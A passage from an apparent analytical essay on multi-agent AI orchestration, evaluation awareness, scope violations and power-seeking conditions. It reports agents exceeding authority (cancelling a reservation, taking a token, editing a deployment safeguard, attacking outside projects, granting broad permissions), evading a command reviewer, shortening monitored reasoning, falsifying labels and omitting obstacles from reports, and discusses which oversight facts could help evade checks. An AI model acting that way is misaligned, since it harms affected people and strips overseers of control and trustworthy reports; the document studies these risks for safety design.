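An agent also learns from its tools what it can affect. Taraz and colleagues describe a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's reservation through an unsecured interface. The man had not asked for this, and the agent couldn't undo it. Restricting the agent's access would have been a more dependable safeguard than leaving the interface out of its instructions.

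However, workers don't always infer what they are part of. An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 relied on components that did not know the overall purpose. Designers can't count on workers either staying ignorant or noticing that a harmless-looking piece belongs to a harmful task.

### Broad knowledge and narrow tasks

If Drexler is right that limiting a system's task doesn't require limiting its knowledge, broad knowledge in a worker might do no harm. His main example is a machine translation system. To translate as well as a person in every field, it would have to understand human motives, sport, technical subjects and much more. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to add knowledge, but the system would still only translate.

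Drexler contrasted two ways to limit what a system does. Designers can restrict each component's knowledge, and he thought that dividing broad tasks among such components could help with safety. They can also train a system for one task and let it learn whatever improves its performance. He expected the boundaries between specialised modules to be soft in practice, because developers would draw them for efficiency and not to restrict their knowledge. For example, a module that translates chemistry textbooks should benefit from models trained on mathematics, and a module for the history of chemistry from models trained on chemistry and general history.

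A language model working from a narrow brief doesn't quite fit either approach. It has broad knowledge, and its developers trained it to follow a very wide range of instructions. Only its brief and tools limit the data worker to converting records, and with a different brief the same model could be the orchestrator. The translation system couldn't be repurposed this way, because its training also limits what it does. Drexler's argument is a good reason not to treat broad knowledge as dangerous in itself, but it gives less reassurance about a general-purpose worker than about a translator.

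He also left open how many tasks are like translation, and he warned that broad understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without constraint. But he thought that knowledge of people could also make systems safer, since a model that has read widely could predict which actions people would approve of. A worker without that knowledge might miss an obvious reason to stop. With it, the checking worker could notice that customers would object to an invoice a hundred times too large, even if its brief asked only about the format.

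### Telling a test from real use

Researchers have measured in detail one kind of deployment knowledge called evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used. The test-gaming that Berglund and colleagues describe depends on this ability.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real interactions. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

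Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the user seemed to be solving an actual problem. The transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test,

$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k,$$

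where $K$ is the number of questions and $v_k$ is 1 if answer $k$ indicates a test and 0 if it indicates real use. If four answers out of five indicate a test, the score is 0.8. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well for one model can do little better than chance for another.

All twelve models did much better than chance. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outperformed that company's older ones. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so current models may well do better. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, which a developer might choose for routine work. Using small models as workers therefore probably reduces this ability without removing it.

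Some of the measured ability may come from writing style. In a separate comparison, six models judged real coding sessions from different models. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the most like real use, and which model produced a session accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The answers also depended on the question. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never indicated a test when Li and colleagues asked about the likely motivation behind the interaction, but it usually did when they asked where the interaction came from. It apparently recognised both that the tasks were useful and that they belonged to a benchmark.

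Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, if the question doesn't inflate the scores and the models answer honestly. Nobody has properly tested either assumption. Models sometimes raise the possibility of a test without being asked. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during its training. Taraz and colleagues, whose models included Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, also often saw agents mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

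A model may register that a prompt is a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that detecting a test and changing safety-related behaviour because of it are separate, and that benchmark results can mislead unless researchers say which they measured.

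None of these studies put such questions to workers inside an orchestrated system, and apparently no other published study has either. The results may not carry over to workers, because the models in Li and colleagues' study read whole transcripts, while a worker sees only its own piece. One question in that study was whether a user or another system would use the output or evaluators would score it. A worker may find this very hard to answer, because its output goes to the orchestrator either way.

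How much a narrow brief helps also depends on how the model recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes models that remember a well-known benchmark from models that deduce from the context that someone is testing them. Dividing the task could remove much of that context, but it wouldn't help if a worker received a complete question from a benchmark it had seen in training. As the title indicates, larger models rely more on context, so narrow briefs might affect them more than smaller ones. Nobody has tested this in a divided system.

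A worker with little context could also mistake real use for a test. The checking worker in the billing example uses the new provider's trial mode, which charges nobody. It could reasonably conclude that the whole job is an exercise, even though the firm will send real invoices the next day. Taraz and colleagues cite a 2026 incident report by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people on the real internet. Withholding deployment facts could make that mistake more likely.

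### Workers with a hidden orchestrator

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) describes an experiment that deliberately hid the orchestrator from workers in some simulations. Fukui ran 365 simulations, each with five agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared three structures. In the first, everyone knew that one agent, Emma, was the leader. In the second, Emma was a hidden orchestrator who edited and redistributed messages at set points. The workers saw these as notices that "Team policy has been updated", and their instructions called them equal team members. The third had no hierarchy. In half of the experimental conditions, every agent also received a long set of ethical principles and an instruction to check each response against them.

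In 180 of the runs, the groups discussed an ethical dilemma for fifteen turns. An automated system in their building made increasingly coercive demands, which ended with an order to choose someone to put out in the freezing cold. The agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write a private monologue that only the researcher saw. Fukui measured what he called dissociation with the index

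$$DI = z(m) + z(p) - z(s),$$

where $m$ is the share of actions that were private monologue, $p$ counts words about protecting people and $s$ counts sexual words. The function $z$ expresses each value as a number of standard deviations above or below the average run.

With the ethical principles in place, groups with a hidden orchestrator scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on this index than groups with a visible leader. The table shows how much of the agents' activity in those conditions was private monologue.

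| Structure | Leader or orchestrator | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 11.2% |
| No hierarchy | None | 6.1% |

The workers under a hidden orchestrator wrote about twice as much private monologue as those under a visible leader. They also differed from one another more than the agents in groups without a hierarchy did. If these differences are real, an orchestrator can affect workers who don't know it exists, which is unsurprising because it edits the messages they read.

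The orchestrator's own behaviour has a simpler explanation than the stress of hidden power that Fukui discusses. It was told in its instructions that the members couldn't directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak publicly. Because the index covers the whole group, the orchestrator alone accounts for roughly half of the difference in monologue between groups with a hidden orchestrator and those with a visible leader.

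The title's claim about protective behaviour also looks weaker in these conditions. Workers under a hidden orchestrator used an average of 24 protective words, compared with 31 for agents in groups without a hierarchy. But the average of 31 apparently includes Emma, who used far more of these words than the other agents when she led or orchestrated a group. Across all five agents, the averages are about 28 with a hidden orchestrator, 30 with a visible leader and 31 with no hierarchy.

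Fukui checked whether the workers had detected the orchestrator by searching their public and private statements for words such as "coordinator", "hidden" and "manipulated". The search flagged 16 of 260 worker-turn combinations, and all 16 were about other subjects, such as censorship in China. Fifty main discussions with four workers and fifteen turns each would produce up to 3,000 combinations, so the search probably covered only a small part of the material. Nobody asked the workers whether they thought someone was editing their messages, and a worker could suspect it without using any of the listed words.

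The other 185 runs tested whether the structure affected ordinary work. The groups reviewed a design for a fictional employee wellness app, and in 125 runs the design contained a contradiction, a security flaw and a hidden privacy setting. Every group in those runs found at least one of the three problems, whatever its structure. Fukui concludes that tests of output alone can miss changes in how agents behave internally. However, the scoring relied on keywords, and all 60 reviews of a clean design also contained at least one of the keywords. The task was also too easy to reveal a moderate loss of performance.

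Fukui registered his hypotheses after collecting the discussion data but before analysing it. They covered the comparison of groups with hidden and visible leaders, but the comparisons of individual agents were exploratory. All the main results come from a single model. Fukui left Llama 3.3 70B out of the main experiment because, in 26 pilot runs of the review task, the share of groups that found any problem fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds.

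Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 readily mentions that it might be in a test. Fukui's scenario of escalating threats and a forced expulsion into the snow could easily raise that suspicion, but his measures don't show whether the agents had it. Some of the private monologue could have come from agents who doubted that the situation was real.

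## The orchestrator and the people who oversee it

An orchestrator almost always needs to know something about the people it works for, because it spends their money, changes their records and must stay within the permission they give it. A worker, by contrast, can often do its job without knowing that an orchestrator exists. The claim that dividing the work moves situational awareness into the orchestrator matters most for safety when that awareness concerns its overseers, because some of what it must know to obey them could also help it evade their oversight.

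### Permission facts and enforcement facts

Overseer facts are either permission facts, which cover what the overseers allow and how to consult them, or enforcement facts, which cover how the overseers would notice a breach and what they would do next. The table illustrates both kinds by adding details to the billing example.

| Group | Overseer fact | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who may approve what | The finance director approves the switch, and the head of support approves letters to customers |
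| Permission | Which actions are out of scope | The system may copy the old invoices but not delete them |
| Permission | When to ask | The system must ask before any step that it can't undo |
| Permission | How to report | The final report must list every record that failed to convert |
| Enforcement | How the checks work | The engineer searches the logs for the word "delete" |
| Enforcement | When the checks are absent | Nobody reads the logs at weekends |
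| Enforcement | What would lead to retraining | The developers retrain the model if they find a false report |

The orchestrator needs the permission facts unless its harness enforces every permission. If it knew only the deadline, it might delete the old invoices to save time. Whether it needs the enforcement facts is much less clear. An accountant can work honestly for years without learning how the auditors choose which invoices to check. If designers could supply the permission facts without the enforcement facts, the relocation claim would hold for overseer facts but be fairly harmless, because the orchestrator would know what it was allowed to do but not how to avoid detection.

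### What it takes to represent a scope

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and had problems with "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

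A scope is the range of actions that someone has authorised. Nobody can list every action in advance for an open-ended job, so a program can't enforce the scope just by looking up each action. The orchestrator has to judge the unlisted ones. It has to work out what an action would affect, whose permission that requires, and whether the permission it already has extends that far, and then go ahead, ask or hold back. A scope is therefore like a rule that gives one of these three answers for any action, and the answer can change whenever someone grants or refuses an approval.

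OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several cases in which the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, got this wrong. OpenAI took 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the model complete that turn with simulated tools. In one case, the user asked for help with duplicate notifications. The model found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The user had authorised debugging, but nothing in the conversation explicitly allowed the model to take the token.

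In another case, the user wanted to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so the model edited the deployment script to make an exception. The user had asked for this, but whoever set up the safeguard presumably had not agreed to it. To handle such a case, a model has to keep track of at least two people with different authority.

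OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. Serious cases were rare. OpenAI's monitor flagged none of the tasks at the highest severity level and 34 at the second-highest, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model sometimes attacked open-source projects outside the exercise, for example by creating fake identities to get malicious code accepted. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

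However, the model often had a fair idea of the scope before it exceeded it. In a group of runs that were especially likely to produce such behaviour, it considered the scope every time in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives some of the model's reasons for proceeding, such as that an action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The model knew that it should ask for permission and did so in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, without an answer from anyone who could approve. In some of these cases it had recognised the messages as automated.

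AISI's exercises may not predict real behaviour, because the model often considered that they might be simulations. Eastern Eye reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs in those exercises, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The order was reversed in OpenAI's own test, which planted a vulnerable service outside the target of some very hard security problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model can apparently respect a boundary in one setting and miss a similar one in another.

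Newer models haven't been consistently better at this either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-6 Astra then improved on most of OpenAI's measures, and GPT-6.1 Astra got worse again. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. An orchestrator faces this trade-off constantly because much of its job is dealing with obstacles, and it would be safe but nearly useless if it asked the finance director about every failed conversion.

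### Whether permission facts can come alone

The best reason to think designers can supply permission facts without enforcement facts is that people already write permission rules down. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets out how its models should behave. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revised version keeps the order of priority among different people's instructions and advises a model to check with someone who might not endorse their request on reflection. A model could learn all this without learning how anyone monitors it.

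OpenAI has also measured the effect of a written confirmation policy, which lists when a model must stop and get the user's approval, such as before some purchases. The tests used realistic workplace software and ambiguous instructions, but there was always a safe way to finish the task. The table shows how often the models caused unintended outcomes.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
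|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model, especially for purchases, where the rule is easy to state. It made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained that model to be careful with consequential actions, and it did not reduce that model's data leaks. Whether data is confidential depends on what it is and who receives it, so a list of when to ask probably covers leaks less well than purchases.

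One argument against a clean separation is that permission rules reveal something about enforcement. An orchestrator that must get the finance director's approval knows of at least one check, and it learns more each time a check stops it. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, a second model reviews certain risky commands. When it blocks one, it sends the first model its verdict and an instruction not to try anything similar. In tests that began just after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs. Nearly all of these attempts were similar commands, which require no knowledge of how the reviewer works. In 0.3% of runs, the model exploited gaps in the reviewer's setup, which required knowing an enforcement fact. GPT-6 Astra made no attempts of either kind.

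Enforcement facts can also have honest uses. An orchestrator that knows nobody reads the logs at weekends could save a risky step for Monday, when an engineer could catch a mistake. If it knows the engineer searches for certain words, it can write log entries that are easy to find. A dishonest orchestrator could use the same two facts to choose when to act and which words to avoid. A designer could instead get most of the benefit from permission rules that prohibit risky steps at weekends and require a standard log format. The orchestrator wouldn't need to know the reasons for the rules, though it might guess them.

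A check can become less effective when a model knows about it, even if nobody explains how to evade it. In one test, OpenAI found that telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could lead it to write a disproportionately short one. Monitors that read only the chain of thought then sometimes missed what the model was doing. This is a good reason to avoid mentioning checks in an orchestrator's instructions where possible, although a check will not stay secret for long if the orchestrator can observe its effects.

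### What training adds

Designers also don't control everything a model learns in training. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one training run meant to improve the model's capabilities. They compared versions from different points in the run, measuring how often the chain of thought showed that the model thought it was in a test.

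The result suggests that a model can start to think about its overseers more without anyone giving it facts about them. A plausible reason is that training rewards a model for scoring well, and working out what the scorer wants can help. But a single run can't establish the cause, and the count covers only what the model wrote. The model might have recognised tests all along and only begun to mention them. The rise also doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, and a model that recognises a test may still not know when the engineer reads the logs. The finding is therefore better evidence that models form general expectations about oversight than that they know how it works in a particular firm.

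OpenAI now measures something closer to enforcement facts. It uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines a test's result. Metagaming increased only slightly during GPT-6 Astra's training, and by different amounts on different data. In the rerun programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown such awareness, GPT-6 Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so evaluation awareness probably doesn't fully explain its better behaviour. But that comparison can't exclude awareness that the model didn't write down.

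Apollo Research is more cautious. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, 41.1% of samples showed evaluation awareness at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of these rates, and because it had only a few days for testing, Apollo concluded that a low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. The later GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Honest reporting is one purpose of permission facts, so here too the weakness seems to be less in what the model knows than in how it uses that knowledge.

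Situational awareness may not always make a model behave worse in real use than in tests. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* summarises an OpenAI study in which models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Berglund and colleagues worry about the opposite pattern. A possible explanation for the study's result is that a model treats a warning as part of the puzzle when it thinks it is in an exercise. If so, an orchestrator that wrongly doubted that its invoices were real could be careless with them, and telling it they were real might make it safer.

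### One informed component

If the orchestrator ends up with most of the overseer facts, having them in one place may help its overseers. The decisions about what is in scope appear in one record instead of across four workers' records. The finance director gets one request to approve the switch, from a component that can explain how it affects the rest of the plan. Developers can also restrict that component more tightly than the others, for example by giving it only the tools for delegating and finishing, as AOrchestra does.

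A single component that judges the scope also makes fewer judgments that can go wrong. Suppose ten workers each decide what is in scope, and each is independently wrong 1% of the time. At least one will be wrong in about 9.6% of runs. If the orchestrator decides for all of them and is wrong just as often, only 1% of runs go wrong, but in those runs all ten workers are wrong. The average number of wrong workers per run is 0.1 in both cases, so centralising the decision concentrates the same amount of error in fewer, larger failures. This is an advantage if a person can catch the orchestrator's mistake before the workers start, and a disadvantage if one large failure does more harm than ten small ones.

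Reid and colleagues emphasise the disadvantage of a single point of control, warning that the orchestrator's limitations can become bottlenecks for the whole system. If it chooses the wrong workers or divides the task inconsistently, the mistake affects everything downstream. Reid and colleagues add that AI agents typically accept flawed input from one another without checking whether it is plausible, as a person might. In their hypothetical supply chain, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units on a chart as 105 thousand, and a purchasing agent then orders materials for the larger number at a premium. An orchestrator's errors would spread in the same way as the forecasting agent's, but to more components at once.

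Uninformed workers make this worse, because they can't tell when a brief exceeds what the overseers allowed. If the orchestrator wrongly concludes that the finance director's approval covers deleting the old invoices, a worker that doesn't know about the approval will probably delete them. A worker that knew what the approval covered could object. Withholding permission facts from workers therefore removes a safeguard, but they can go without enforcement facts with very little loss of protection.

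The informed component also usually has the authority to act on what it knows, and it can pass that authority on. In one case OpenAI flagged, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge code when certain conditions were met. The model gave the helper access to every available action across its chat, source-control and task-system connections, turned off approval for individual actions, and put it on a schedule. The task didn't require such broad permissions, and the model didn't ask before granting them. The person who approved the helper would have had no reason to expect them.

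Inspecting one component is also less useful if its reasoning is hard to monitor. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra can do much more without writing out any reasoning. Restricting the orchestrator achieves less if workers take instructions from elsewhere. In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task could reach a message board that contained improper instructions, such as a request to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples. GPT-6 Astra read or used the board in 27% of samples but never followed the instructions.

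Most of these objections are to the orchestrator's authority rather than its knowledge, and it can have the knowledge without the authority. An orchestrator can know that it isn't allowed to delete invoices while the harness decides which workers get the tools to delete them. The helper could have been limited in the same way, with a person approving any new permissions. Gathering the knowledge in one component then looks like a modest gain, as long as that component can't grant itself or its workers more authority.

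More information may even improve the informed component's behaviour. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of Apollo Research's 10,000 baseline runs. In 20,000 further runs, the prompts included an explanation of how inaccurate data would harm those models, and Astra falsified no labels. At the baseline rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels. The difference came from knowing the consequences of the work, which is close to a purpose fact, rather than from knowing how anyone would check the labels.

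### Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking

An orchestrator that knows a lot about its overseers would not necessarily turn against them. In the second essay of a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith lists seven conditions that must hold before an AI "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks to gain or keep power in harmful ways that nobody intended. Four conditions concern agency, two concern motivation, and the last concerns incentives. The two right-hand columns of the table apply them to orchestrators, which Carlsmith does not do.

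| Condition | What it requires | Does awareness alone satisfy it? | Does an orchestrator's job tend to satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | The AI can search for plans, choose among them and carry them out | No | Yes |
| Planning-driven behaviour | Such planning produces its actions in the case at hand | No | Mostly |
| Coherent execution | It sticks to a plan long enough to complete it | No | Yes, in long jobs |
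| Considering rogue options | Its search includes plans for gaining power | Only in part | No |
| Concern for outcomes | It cares at least a little about what happens in the world | No | Often |
| Long enough time horizon | It cares about outcomes far enough ahead to gain power and use it | No | Only as far as the job lasts |
| Incentives | Going rogue is its best option overall, by its own standards | No | No |

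Awareness alone doesn't fully satisfy any of these conditions. It matters most for the fourth, because an AI can't consider seizing power without knowing enough about the world to recognise the opportunity. Carlsmith notes that even a well-informed planner may never include such a plan in its search. The first three conditions come mainly from the orchestrator's job rather than its knowledge. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the agency and motivation conditions, though he expects many useful tasks to have horizons too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. A billing move that ends on 30 September is probably one of those tasks.

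Carlsmith analyses the last condition by comparing the AI's best rogue option with its best ordinary one. His example is an employee who could hack her firm's payment system for about $10 million. Her decision depends on her chance of success, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how happy she is in her job. He doesn't put this into a formula, but a simple version would be that an AI goes rogue if

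$$p\,(A - I) - (1 - p)\,F > S,$$

where $p$ is its estimate of the chance of success, $A$ is how much it values the power it would gain, $I$ is how much it dislikes what it would have to do, $F$ is how much it dislikes failing, and $S$ is the value of its best ordinary option.

The two groups of overseer facts affect different parts of this formula. Enforcement facts mainly change $p$. Suppose $A$ and $F$ are 10, $I$ is 2 and $S$ is 1. Going rogue is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 61%. An orchestrator that knows an engineer is watching might put the chance at 30% and not go rogue, while one that knows nobody is watching might put it at 90%. So learning about enforcement can deter an orchestrator if the enforcement is good, or encourage it to go rogue if the enforcement is weak. The orchestrator has to know about a check to be deterred by it, but a check that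 blocks an action outright works even if the orchestrator doesn't know about it.

Permission facts matter more for $I$. An orchestrator that is averse to exceeding its authority can act on that aversion only if it knows where its authority ends. Withholding permission facts in the hope of keeping it harmless would therefore weaken one possible restraint on it.

Carlsmith thinks building agents from more modular pieces might make them safer, but adds that his analysis still applies to the agent as a whole. Since the orchestrator mostly plans and the workers mostly act, a developer who tested the two separately could find that neither meets all the conditions, even if the whole system does.

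## Coordination by fixed code, by people or by several planners

Developers who don't want an informed AI orchestrator can give its job to ordinary code, to people, or to several AI components that each do part of it. Each option puts the facts the orchestrator would have needed in a different place, and each has a drawback.

### A million steps with a loop as the orchestrator

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a pile of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, solve the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. They gave each move to a separate worker.

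Each worker received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure for finding the next move. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the worker had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The worker replied with its move and the resulting position, and the only orchestrator, a short loop of code, passed both to the next worker.

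A model that makes one error in a thousand steps would do very well on most benchmarks, but it has almost no chance of finishing this puzzle alone. If each step is right with probability $p$, the chance of $s$ steps without an error is $p^s$. With $p = 0.999$, the model is more likely than not to make an error within the first 700 steps, and its chance of getting through all 1,048,575 without one is about $10^{-456}$.

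Meyerson and colleagues therefore had several workers attempt each step independently, and the harness accepted an answer once it was $k$ votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The odds of a wrong vote against a right one are $(1-p)/p$, and requiring a lead of $k$ raises those odds to the power $k$. The chance that every step comes out right is then

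$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle with an error rate of 0.1%.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of no error in the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first answer wins) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The experiment used a lead of three. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task, so a task a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four at the same error rate. The harness also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because rambling answers were often confused. Accuracy fell to around 90% once answers passed about 700 tokens.

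Voting is another reason, besides secrecy, to keep the pieces tiny, because workers can agree on a long series of moves only if they all get every move right. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, solving the puzzle at this error rate would cost more than 10,000 times as much if each worker were given 10,000 moves instead of one.

### Knowledge used up at design time

The workers' instructions mentioned the goal of the puzzle, but the workers did not need to know it to follow the procedure. No part of the running system had to work out how to solve the puzzle, because the designers had put the solution into every worker's instructions. They did this to test whether models can carry out a known strategy for a very long time, separately from whether they can think of one.

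The designers also relied on the number of disks, 20, being even, which the procedure doesn't state. Moving the smallest disk clockwise brings an even pile to the third peg and an odd pile to the second. With 21 disks, every worker could follow the procedure perfectly, every vote could confirm the move the procedure prescribes, and the loop would stop with the tower on the wrong peg. The relocation claim rests on the assumption that something in the running system must hold whatever the workers lack. Nothing in this system holds the fact that the number of disks is even, but the system still solves the puzzle as long as that fact is true.

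Voting can't supply a fact that all the workers lack. The formula assumes that errors are independent, and in the experiment they mostly were. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. But if the data worker's brief in the billing example doesn't mention the old invoices, ten copies of that worker will probably all leave them out. If only 10% of workers read an instruction correctly and the rest misread it in the same way, the right answer has about a 1 in 730 chance of winning with a required lead of three. Requiring a larger lead would make the wrong answer even more likely to win.

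One step in the puzzle needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the worker mistook the bottom disk of one pile for the top one. The instructions showed only by example which end of a list was the top, so a small gap in the brief may have caused the mistake.

### Tasks that a fixed procedure can run

Fixed code works as an orchestrator if someone already knows the procedure, the harness can tell whether two answers agree, and a short record contains everything the next step needs. Each worker must also be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Converting a firm's customer records fits these conditions well, as do many payroll and tax calculations. The women who passed cards to one another at Los Alamos worked in much the same way, following a sequence that Frankel had prepared.

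Fixed code is much less suited to deciding what to do when the new billing provider rejects half the records. The designers could add a rule for that case, but only if they thought of it. A fixed program also doesn't detect when its designers' facts go out of date. If they wrote it for a copy of the database and someone later connected it to the live one, it would run just as smoothly. With fixed code, the firm mainly loses the ability to respond to events that nobody foresaw, and open-ended work has many of those.

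Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting the system choose its own steps. One kind of agent splits a problem into two simpler ones and proposes a way to combine the answers. Other agents vote on the proposed splits, and the process repeats until the pieces are simple enough or it reaches a fixed depth. With enough votes, this system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and solved about 95% of six-digit problems. In this design, an AI component has to read the whole problem before splitting it, as an orchestrator does. The multiplication results don't show how much this matters, because no agent needs to know whose numbers they are or why someone wants the product. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no such decomposition, or none that is practical to find.

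When a model writes the script that replaces the orchestrator, as in Claude Code, the system again has an informed AI component, but only until the script is written. This is still a modest gain in safety, because a component that has stopped running can't react to an unguarded password that a worker finds two hours later. Meyerson and colleagues expect further benefits from dividing work into very small pieces, including easier auditing and less opportunity for agents to collude, but their experiments didn't measure either.

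### People choosing among options

People could orchestrate the work instead. Drexler argued that competition gives them little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose among at their own pace. He accepted that tactical situations may require faster and better responses than people can give. In some fields, human decisions are part of the task anyway. For example, law and institutional rules typically require human oversight of clinical research.

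This arrangement leaves the choice with people, but much of the knowledge is still in an AI component. The planning service needs information about the deadline, the old invoices and the live database to suggest good ways of moving the billing service. It has almost as much information as an orchestrator would, but lacks the authority to act. Critics can reply that such broad knowledge is itself dangerous. A service that can plan how to cure cancer needs knowledge of laboratories, regulators, money and people, and it could use that knowledge to make a harmful plan look attractive.

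Drexler's answer is partly to avoid such broad assignments. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as a single task for one generic system, because the work already consists of very different tasks run by different people. This division makes a broad planner less necessary, but someone still has to decide which narrow tasks would together produce a cure, and that person may well want a planner's help.

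Drexler also saw that the danger of manipulation depends on what developers train an adviser to do. If they reward it for the results that follow its advice, it can earn more reward by steering people towards the option that scores best. In the billing example, knowing what persuades the finance director would help it do that. If they reward it only for predicting what would happen under each option, its reward doesn't depend on which option the director picks, and facts about her become much less useful. So a designer can reduce an adviser's need for facts about its overseers without making it less informed about the job. Drexler warned, though, that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

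The most serious problem with human orchestrators may be their speed. Carlsmith worries that competition will push slow humans out of the process. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains the pressure. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a project takes, speeding up everything else can make the project at most $1/h$ times faster. If human review takes a tenth of the time, for example, the project can't become more than ten times faster, however fast the other workers are. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude has written more of the code. Drexler's argument could still hold if people stopped checking every line and only chose the strategy, which takes far less time.

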